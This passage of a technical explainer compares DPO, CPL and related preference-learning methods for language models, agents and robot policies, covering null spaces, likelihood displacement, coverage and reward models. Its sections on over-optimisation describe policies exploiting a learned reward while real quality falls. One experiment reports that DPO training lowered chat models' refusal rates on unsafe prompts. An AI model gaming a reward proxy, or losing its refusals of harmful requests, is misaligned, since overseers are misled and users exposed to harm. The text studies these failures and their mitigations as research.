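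Both trajectories in a pair begin with the same question, and a complete trajectory ends with an answer. But the same web search can return different results at different times, so the deterministic derivation doesn't strictly apply. A trajectory might score well because a search happened to return a useful page, and DPO would then encourage the decisions that preceded that search. The scoring model may reduce this problem by assessing the reasoning as well as the answer.

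The published loss also uses the log-ratio of the whole trajectory, which includes the tool outputs, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention excluding them. If an implementation follows the formula literally, the model can reduce its loss by predicting web pages better. For example, making each of the 5,000 tokens on a page 0.1% more likely adds about 5 to the log-ratio. With β = 0.1, this increases the trajectory's score by 0.5 without changing any of the agent's decisions.

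Even so, DPO improved the fine-tuned agent on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 percentage points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, its score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. WebExplorer-8B, a similar-sized agent trained with online reinforcement learning, scored higher than the DPO agent on three benchmarks and lower on the other three. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in search fees, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. DPO needs searches to create the trajectories, but not during training. The gains suggest that DPO can work even when its assumptions are violated to some extent, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of random search results or tool text.

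The main differences between the three settings are as follows:

| | DPO on single answers | DPO on agent trajectories | CPL on robot clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | Complete answers | Complete attempts at a task | Clips, often cut from longer recordings |
| Start state | Same prompt | Same task | Can differ |
| Dynamics | Deterministic | Often random, because of users and live tools | Any in theory, treated as deterministic in the MetaWorld labels |
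| Reference policy | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Discount | None between tokens | None in OffSeeker, but some multi-turn methods use one | The judge's γ in theory, 1 in the experiments |
| Action space | Finite set of tokens | Finite set of tokens, grouped into turns | Continuous motor commands |

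## What goes wrong when the policy sees only a fixed set of comparisons?

The convergence results for DPO and CPL assume unlimited comparisons that cover every possible behaviour. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible answers or movements, and many policies fit the data equally well. Some of these policies mostly produce behaviour that no judge has seen.

### Many policies with the same loss

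Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and three possible actions. Judges have compared only the first two, and each won half the time. The CPL loss is lowest when the policy gives these two actions equal probabilities, because the policy then predicts that each will win half the time. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore both reach the minimum loss of 0.69, even though the second takes the unseen third action 80% of the time.

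The problem remains even when the judges are unanimous. If they all prefer the first action to the second and α is 1, a policy of (0.9, 0.1, 0) makes the first action nine times as probable as the second and has a loss of 0.105. A policy of (0.1, 0.001, 0.899) makes it 100 times as probable and has a loss of 0.010. The second policy fits the comparisons better, although it takes the preferred action only a tenth of the time.

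To generalise the example, Hejna and colleagues describe the dataset as a table in which each row is a comparison and each column is an action in a particular state. With γ = 1, an entry is 1 if the action appears in the preferred segment, −1 if it appears in the rejected segment, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a row by the policy's log-probabilities gives the gap between the two segments' scores, apart from the factor α. The loss depends only on these gaps, so any change to the log-probabilities that leaves every gap the same also leaves the loss the same. The set of such changes is called the *null space* of the table.

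In the example, one of these changes is to subtract 1.61 from the log-probabilities of both compared actions. This reduces each probability from 0.5 to 0.1, so the third action's probability must rise from 0 to 0.8 to keep the total at 1. That rise doesn't affect any gap, because the third action's column contains only zeros. The same construction works in larger tasks if some recorded actions can change together in this way and each affected state has at least one unseen action.

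The null space is usually very large. The 3.1 million pairs in the fully ranked MetaWorld dataset come from 2,500 segments, so at most 2,499 of the differences between segment scores are independent. If the network could set the log-probability of each of the 160,000 recorded actions separately, it could change them in more than 157,000 independent ways without affecting the loss.

### Why the reference policy doesn't close the gap

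As an earlier example showed, DPO can also favour an answer that nobody has judged. Its derivation includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the loss depends only on differences between log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and judges compare only A and B and are evenly split. Both compared answers have a log-ratio of 0.22 under the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and −1.39 under (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The difference is 0 in each case, so DPO gives the two policies the same loss.

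If C's reward is 2.77 higher than that of A and B, the second policy is the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty with β = 1. The comparisons are consistent with this reward because none of them includes C. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adapted CPL's null-space proof to DPO and related methods. They note that these methods turn the implicit reward directly into a policy, so an arbitrary reward for an unseen answer becomes an arbitrary probability of giving it.

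When several policies share the lowest loss, training in practice usually ends up at one near where it started, which is the reference policy or a cloned one. In the evenly split example, the votes for A and B push the policy in opposite directions with equal weight under DPO, so it doesn't move.

Starting near the reference policy gives less protection when the rejected answer is common. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and judges prefer A to B. If training multiplies A's weight by 1.65, divides B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone, the new probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. C becomes more likely only because B becomes less likely and the probabilities must still sum to 1.

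Shared network parameters also limit the possible solutions, because the probabilities of similar answers tend to change together. This helps when the unseen answers that gain probability are paraphrases of the preferred answer, but it can make bad answers more likely. Engineers can also stop training before the policy has moved far, but they need a way to measure quality to know when to stop.

These restraints can fail even in a very small problem. Rafailov and colleagues built a decision tree with three choices at each step and gave the learner a single comparison between two paths. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate the preferred path, then applied DPO and two similar methods. All three methods lowered the probabilities of the compared paths and moved substantial probability to paths outside the dataset.

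### Regularisers

A regulariser is an extra term or weight in the loss that favours some solutions over others. CPL's main one multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(\zeta^+)-\lambda\,S_\theta(\zeta^-)\big)\right].$$

With the original loss, lowering both segments' scores by the same amount δ has no effect. With λ, the same change reduces the gap by (1 − λ)δ and so raises the loss. In the three-action example with λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Training therefore favours the first policy, which keeps to the recorded actions. With λ = 0.5, each update lowers the rejected segment's log-probabilities only half as strongly as it raises the preferred segment's.

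Hejna and colleagues took this idea from An and colleagues' direct method and found that it worked best of the regularisers they tried. It slightly distorts what the policy learns from the comparisons. If judges prefer the first action to the second 75% of the time, the original loss with α = 1 is lowest when the policy's probabilities for the two actions are in the ratio 75 to 25. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a ratio of about 77 to 23.

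They also tried adding a behaviour-cloning term to the loss. This keeps the policy close to the data more directly, but it treats actions from preferred and rejected segments alike. If most of the recordings are poor, a strong cloning term makes the policy imitate poor behaviour.

The reference policy in KL-constrained CPL leaves the same gap as in DPO, so Hejna and colleagues combined it with λ. The table gives the loss of each policy in the three-action example, using reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Only the comparison within a row is meaningful:

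| Regulariser | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| Behaviour cloning with a weight of 1 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Reference policy alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reference policy and λ = 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

Some language-model methods use a more selective form of cloning. Liu and colleagues describe two, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which date from around the same time as DPO and add a term for imitating a single good answer. RRHF imitates the highest-ranked of several candidates, while SLiC-HF imitates either an answer from the fine-tuning data or the best of the model's own answers.

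### When the preferred answer loses probability

One visible result of this freedom is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable even though the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports experiments that each trained a model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced it. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. Both drops are measured to the lowest point in training and averaged over ten prompts.

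*Unintentional Unalignment* explains this through the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's internal summary of the text so far. A training step moves this summary in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction may be very different from that of the preferred token's vector.

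For example, suppose the first number in a token's vector measures negation and the second measures emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1). Moving the summary by this amount changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real training also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token.

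For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers in each comparison. They then trained models on groups of 512 comparisons chosen by this score. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict whether preferred answers would lose probability.

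A further experiment tested a case where displacement could do harm. Two chat models each generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in a set from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance, and another model broke the ties. DPO training on these comparisons should have made refusals more common, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

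In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and the lost probability can go to answers that comply. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented refusal rates from falling. Adding a cloning term also prevented this, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

The experiment shows that displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended, but its many near-identical pairs made displacement unusually likely. The researchers acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement occurred even though the models wrote both answers themselves at the start of training, so using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent it. It was still an active research problem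 in 2026, when *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tried to solve it with a different measure of distance from the reference policy.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In the two-stage method, *over-optimisation* means that the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its behaviour stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. They could then track the first model's score, which they treated as the true score, while optimising a policy against the second. DPO may still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

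Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three direct methods: DPO; IPO, whose squared loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the two answers; and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When β was small enough to allow large changes, the best results often came after only 25% of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for explicit reward models also fitted the win rates well:

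$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})},$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. With positive b, performance peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The close fit doesn't prove that the cause is the same, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

For DPO and SLiC, win rate had almost no relationship to how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences on a comparison dataset. The loss didn't predict win rate any better. We would expect this if many policies fit the comparisons equally well, because the loss measures only that fit. Engineers therefore can't rely on these usual training statistics to decide when to stop training, and have to generate answers and evaluate them separately.

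One known symptom of over-optimisation is longer answers. In a linear regression, length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for smaller models than for larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features. But a version of DPO that corrected for length still over-optimised, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the probability of the preferred answers. As this probability fell, the win rate rose at first and then dropped. A model's answers can therefore improve while the preferred answers become somewhat less likely. If the reference policy has just learned to imitate the preferred answers, almost any change from it will make those exact answers less likely.

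### Importance sampling

In June 2025, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offered a more specific explanation for why DPO's restraint weakens during training. Let ρ be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. When ρ is small, the DPO loss for one comparison is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx 0.69-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

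The second term widens the gap between the two answers, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy generated both answers, the squared term has on average the same effect on training as a KL penalty, apart from a constant factor. If the reference policy generated them, this is true only while the two policies are similar. Once they have diverged, the squared term can lower the probabilities of both recorded answers and so shift probability to answers outside the dataset.

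Their correction uses *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each comparison receives the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}.$$

A pair counts for more when the current policy is more likely to generate its answers. For example, if training has cut each answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights because a few comparisons with very large weights could otherwise dominate training.

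The weight has to multiply each update as a constant. If training also minimised the weight, the policy could reduce the loss by making both recorded answers improbable, which the correction should prevent.

A summarisation experiment used a model of 3 billion parameters, with a fixed reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, as did a version with an added cloning term. The weighted version, IS-DPO, didn't get worse over two passes through the data and stayed much closer to the reference policy. An earlier method, χPO, which uses a stronger penalty, also avoided over-optimisation at this setting. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

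Importance sampling can't supply information about answers that the dataset lacks, so the policy doesn't learn which of them are good. The estimate is unbiased only if the reference policy could have generated everything the current policy generates. When the policy moves away from the answers in the dataset, the weights shrink and training on those comparisons almost stops. This prevents further damage, and Nguyen and colleagues consider it useful because it works like early stopping without a separate evaluation set.

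### How much of the response space the data must cover

Coverage theory asks what data a method needs before we can guarantee a good policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with the two-stage method in the case where the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset. Their strong condition, *global coverage*, requires a number C such that

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\le C$$

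for every policy π, prompt x and answer y. Since a policy could always give the same answer, the reference policy must in effect give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. With reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, C is 5. If one answer has a reference probability of one in a million, C is at least a million, and even a large dataset may not include that answer.

*Local coverage* requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough for the two-stage method, while DPO needs global coverage. This is because the two-stage method generates answers from the current policy during training and measures the penalty on them, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to give answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. DPO calculates log-ratios only for answers in the dataset.

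Suppose the reference policy gives A and B probabilities of almost 0.5 each and C a probability of one in a million. The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a KL divergence of about 10.6 from the reference. With β = 0.1, the two-stage method subtracts 1.06 from this policy's expected reward, so the policy scores higher than (0.5, 0.5, 0) only if the reward model rates C at least 1.3 above A and B. The reward model could make such an error, because it wasn't trained on C either, but the error would have to be large. DPO assigns the two policies the same loss even without such an error. If the reference probability of C were exactly zero, DPO's solution could have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

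Local coverage is a substantive condition because even a small KL divergence allows very large ratios for individual answers, as Song and colleagues show. With a divergence of 1, an answer that the policy gives a probability of 0.1 could have a ratio as high as e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee is useful only if the largest ratio among nearby policies is reasonably small.

These results describe the worst case, and a network that generalises well can do better. Suppose three answers differ only in warmth, with levels 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Judges compare only the first two and prefer the warmer one. If the network can represent only implicit rewards that rise or fall steadily with warmth, training might give the answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred answer becomes less probable because the policy extrapolates to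 the third answer, which is even warmer.

This is an improvement if people prefer the warmest answer, but it is a mistake if they find that answer insincere. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can generalise in this way to find the best answer even when the dataset contains only worse ones, if the data are sufficient for the kind of functions the network can represent. Without such generalisation, DPO may raise the probability of bad answers instead.

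It is less certain that coverage explains why online methods often do better in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data convincingly accounted for the difference. The theory shows that DPO can fail on incomplete data where the two-stage method has a guarantee, but we can't infer that poor coverage caused any particular failure.

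### Why errors compound in robots

A robot's unfamiliar action can lead to an unfamiliar state. If the gripper drifts past the drawer handle in a way that no recording shows, the next camera image also differs from anything in the dataset. The training data doesn't directly show what to do there, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. Hejna and colleagues give this as the reason policies perform badly when they extrapolate too far beyond their data.

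Even rare mistakes matter over many steps. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of taking an unfamiliar action at each step and never recovers from it. Over 64 steps, it has a 47% chance of making this mistake, and an average of 17 steps are affected. Over 128 steps, the average rises to 56, more than three times as many. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be only 0.64 and 1.28.

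Language models have a version of this problem because each token becomes part of the text that determines the next one. But a model has usually been trained on a huge variety of text before preference training begins, including text with mistakes. A robot policy trained from scratch on a few thousand clips has learned from much less data.

Imperfect recordings can help here. Hejna and colleagues collected their data from policies that succeeded about half the time and chose their actions partly at random, so the clips include errors and some of what happened afterwards, which perfect demonstrations would leave out. Labelling more pairs of the same clips gives the policy more information about the recorded actions but adds no new states.

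### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to let the current policy act and ask judges to compare the results. If the policy has moved to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), 96% of randomly sampled pairs will contain the previously unseen action. If that action is bad, judges will reject it whenever it appears beside a better one, and the next round of training will make it less likely. Nguyen and colleagues report that online methods still over-optimise, but perform better at the same distance from the reference policy.

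New answers from the policy can help even without new judgements. Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, that trains on the original comparisons with the DPO loss and uses new, unlabelled answers to estimate the KL penalty. In their summarisation experiment, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy.

Generating new answers from a language model takes computing time and perhaps a judge's time, and engineers can discard a bad answer. A physical robot has to perform every movement in real time, someone may have to put the drawer and other objects back afterwards, and an unfamiliar action can damage the arm. In Hejna and colleagues' simulations, PPO used 3.84 million additional steps of experience. At ten steps a second, a single real arm would need about 107 hours of continuous movement to collect that many, plus time to reset the task. Fresh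 comparisons could require far fewer steps, since judges need only a sample of clips, but a robot would still have to perform the movements in each new clip. Hejna and colleagues leave an online version of CPL to future work.

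## What does a separate reward model offer that the direct methods give up?

A reward model learns from the same comparisons as a direct method, so it can't contain extra information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that generating new answers and scoring them with the reward model doesn't add any such information either. Any advantage must come from how training uses the comparisons. A reward model could represent rewards that the policy can't, score behaviour that no judge has seen, or let an algorithm join good parts of different recordings. It could also be easier to learn than a policy.

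### When the policy can't represent the true reward

A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so its log-ratios can represent only some reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns when the true reward isn't one of them, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

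They treat each reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and answer. The rewards that the policy can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\,D_{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'|x)\big),$$

where n is the number of times judges compared the pair, p\* is the true probability that they prefer y, and p_θ is the policy's prediction. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface. If the true reward lies on the surface, every prediction can be correct and the frequencies don't matter. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and DPO puts most of the error on pairs that judges rarely compared.

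Their example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the answers are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C, and β is 1. DPO then has to match the gap of 1 between their rewards, which requires θ = 1. This makes A more likely but cuts the probability of B, the best answer, to 0.09. If almost all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO settles at θ = −0.5 instead:

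| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Two-stage method with the exact reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training if the mix of comparisons is wrong. Poor coverage doesn't cause this, because the reference policy gives each of the three answers a probability of one third.

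The last row assumes the reward model is exactly right. If the reward model could represent only the same one-parameter family as the policy, it would learn rewards of 1, −1 and 0 from the comparisons between A and C, and reinforcement learning would lead to the same bad policy as DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model and the policy's log-probabilities can represent the same rewards, both methods reach the same policy under exact optimisation. With a reference policy, their proof also requires that the network can represent the optimum. The expressiveness argument therefore holds only if the reward model can represent something the policy can't, but engineers usually build both from the same network.

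Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. It relies on the fact that different rewards can lead a limited policy to the same optimum. In the example, adding 1.5 to the rewards of both A and B gives no reason to change θ near the start of training, because θ can only raise one by lowering the other. After subtracting 1 from each true reward, we can split them into two parts:

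$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can represent the first part, which favours B, and δ absorbs the second. A penalty prevents δ from absorbing anything that should change the policy:

$$\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{ref}(y_i|x_i)\Big\|^2,$$

where the sum covers both answers in each of the n comparisons. The guarantee that AuxDPO finds the two-stage optimum applies when β is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1, it would reach only the third row of the table.

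AuxDPO outperformed DPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on comparisons made from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The experiments didn't include the two-stage method, so they don't show how much of the gap to it AuxDPO closes. They also don't isolate the cause of the improvement, because AuxDPO beat DPO both when only a small part of the network was trainable, as the theory predicts, and when every parameter was trainable.

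### Using data that nobody has labelled

A trained reward model can score any answer or movement, whereas the basic DPO and CPL losses can only use labelled pairs. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first train several reward models on the comparisons. They then label every step of a larger set of unlabelled recordings with the models' average score, and train a robot policy on the result. They report strong performance on MetaWorld with as few as ten comparisons, although their algorithm chooses which clips the judge compares.

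For a language model, the unlabelled data are usually prompts. Swamy and colleagues tested whether extra prompts help by having a model write summaries for them and ranking the summaries with a reward model. This nearly tripled the training data but barely improved the results. Robot recordings probably help more because they show what happens after each action, which is already known for a language model. Extra prompts could still help if they covered kinds of request that the comparisons lack.

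A direct method can also learn from unlabelled recordings, and behaviour cloning is the simplest way to do so. Yang and colleagues, in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, extract more from them. Before using any preferences, they train a network to predict the *successor measure* M(s,a,s′), the discounted number of times the policy will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s. The value of an action for any reward is then

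$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

For example, if pulling the handle leads to a predicted 0.8 discounted visits to the open-drawer state, the pull has a value of 0.8 when that state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. If someone later changes the rewards, they can use the same predictions to calculate the pull's value for the new task under the same policy.

The network approximates M as the dot product of two vectors, F(s,a,z) and B(s′), where z is a vector that specifies the task. The value of an action for that task is F(s,a,z)·z, and the policy chooses the action with the highest value. To find z from comparisons, the method averages B over the states in each segment and searches for a z that has a larger dot product with the preferred segment's average than with the other's. If B is fixed, this is a convex problem with a few hundred variables, which is much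 easier than training a network. The full method then fine-tunes the network and z together.

The derivation assumes that the reward is a linear function of B, so z also serves as the weights of a very small reward function, which is much simpler than a separate reward network. On three types of simulated robot, a version that first trained an explicit reward model scored 14–24% lower. Reducing the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10% on one of these robots, although CPL and P-IQL weren't tested for comparison. The method did badly on a navigation task whose goal lay in an area that the recordings rarely visited, so it still needs recordings of the relevant behaviour.

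### Joining parts of different recordings

P-IQL can learn a sequence of actions that appears in no single recording. After it has attached learned rewards to the recorded steps, it trains three networks with implicit Q-learning. The value network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\,\big],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ moves it towards the value of the best one, without asking the network about actions that nobody recorded. The Q-network learns to predict the reward plus γV(s′). The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp((Q−V)/α) so that better actions count for more.

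Suppose we have three recordings of the drawer task. In the first, the gripper starts on the left, moves to the handle and drifts away. In the second, it starts on the right, moves to the handle and opens the drawer. In the third, it starts on the left and moves away from the drawer. The learned reward is 1 for opening the drawer and 0 for everything else, and τ and γ are both 0.9.

At the handle, pulling has a value of 1 and drifting away has a value of 0, so V is 0.9. Moving from the left to the handle then has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the recording of this movement ended in failure. Moving away has a value of 0. The policy therefore learns to approach from the left, as in one recording, and then pull, as in another. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*. It is an example of dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states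 that follow it.

CPL has no step that passes value back from the pull to the approach. If a judge prefers the successful recording to the one where the gripper drifts away, the update also discourages the useful approach in the rejected recording, unless other comparisons correct it. A judge who uses regret can provide those comparisons, because she would prefer a short clip of the approach to one of the gripper moving away. She considers what the arm can do once it reaches the handle, so in effect she does the dynamic programming herself. Stitching is therefore most useful when judges consider only the reward within each clip, or when they have compared too few of the useful movements.

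It also requires that the recordings pass through similar states and that the reward model is roughly right. An error of 0.1 in the reward at every step can add up to an error of 10 in the value when γ is 0.99. The network may also join recordings that only look compatible, such as one where the drawer is locked and one where it isn't. In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues mention a 2025 method that limits stitching to reduce over-optimisation of learned rewards.

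### A Q-function without a reward network

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the dynamic programming but remove the reward network. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, which we can calculate by rearranging the usual equation:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

In the drawer example, moving to the handle has a Q-value of 0.81, the same as the discounted value of the next state, so the implied reward is 0. Pulling the drawer open ends the task and has an implied reward of 1. Inverse preference learning (IPL) adds up these implied rewards over each segment and trains the Q-network with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then updates the value network as implicit Q-learning does, using both labelled and unlabelled recordings, and repeats the two steps.

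IPL needs a penalty on the squared implied rewards. Comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the Q-values could otherwise keep growing. Without the penalty, the score on one simulated walking task fell from 60 to 5.

Like P-IQL, IPL assumes that people judge by partial return. Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL reduces to DPO when an episode contains only one action. For longer tasks IPL is a compromise, because it still trains a Q-network, a value network and a policy. Its implied reward also keeps changing during training, which made learning unstable on some datasets. It still matched or beat their explicit reward model on six of eight datasets, with 20% fewer parameters. This suggests that stitching depends on the value function and doesn't need a separate reward network.

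### Is judging easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues offer a different reason to keep the reward model. They set out to explain why methods that train on new answers scored by a reward model usually do better in practice, even though their theorem implies that the two approaches should give the same result when they use equivalent networks.

One experiment compared DPO with and without a separate reward model by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For a fair comparison, both approaches used the DPO loss, and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same comparisons as the policy. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This outperformed ordinary DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with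 DPO, without any new human judgements.

Several explanations didn't fit their results. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data, so differences in regularisation couldn't explain the whole gap. Extra prompts gave only a small gain, which counted against the idea that more training pairs make the optimisation easier. They also considered whether reward models benefit more from varied data, but an online round still improved a DPO policy when all the original answers came from a single model.

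Their own explanation is that learning to recognise a good answer can take fewer comparisons than learning to produce one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to go from every square. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for a simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all the policies that the network can represent.

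Two further experiments support this explanation. The first compared ordinary reward models, which read a whole summary and give it one score, with models that add up token log-probabilities as DPO does. The ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately and were better at picking the best of many new summaries. In the second, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. Judging summaries therefore doesn't seem to need a large network.

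The experiments are careful, but they cover one task and one family of models, and much of the argument works by ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. A small reward model can represent the judging rule, which shows that the rule is simple to represent but not that it takes fewer comparisons to learn.

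The argument could apply to robots, because checking whether a drawer is open is much easier than controlling an arm. But if people compare behaviours by regret, the network has to learn the optimal advantage, which contains the same information as the optimal policy, so there may be no rule simpler than the policy to learn.

### When the reward model is wrong

These arguments mostly assume that engineers can train a good reward model. Hejna and Sadigh found that training one for too little or too long hurt performance. Choosing when to stop usually requires holding back some comparisons for testing, and these are hard to spare when there are only a few hundred. Their method, IPL, replaces these choices with one setting, the strength of its penalty. When Hejna and Sadigh limited both methods to about 14,000 parameters, the reward model was too small to fit the comparisons, and the resulting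 policy did worse than IPL's.

Errors can also pass from the reward model to the Q-function and then to the policy. Hejna and Sadigh say this is why results varied more between training runs with explicit reward models (an average standard deviation of 8.2 points) than with IPL (4.8). On MetaWorld with 1,000 comparisons, however, IPL varied more.

Learned rewards can be inaccurate. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, the rewards learned on two simulated walking tasks clustered around the middle of the range, while the true rewards varied widely. OPRIDE tries to limit the effect of such errors by training several value networks and lowering the discount factor where their estimates differ most, so that doubtful future rewards count for less. This gives engineers more networks and settings to manage.

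Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that DPO is sensitive to errors in the reference policy, just as PPO is to errors in the reward model. The reference policy is likely to be wrong when a dataset's answers come from several unknown models and engineers have to estimate it.

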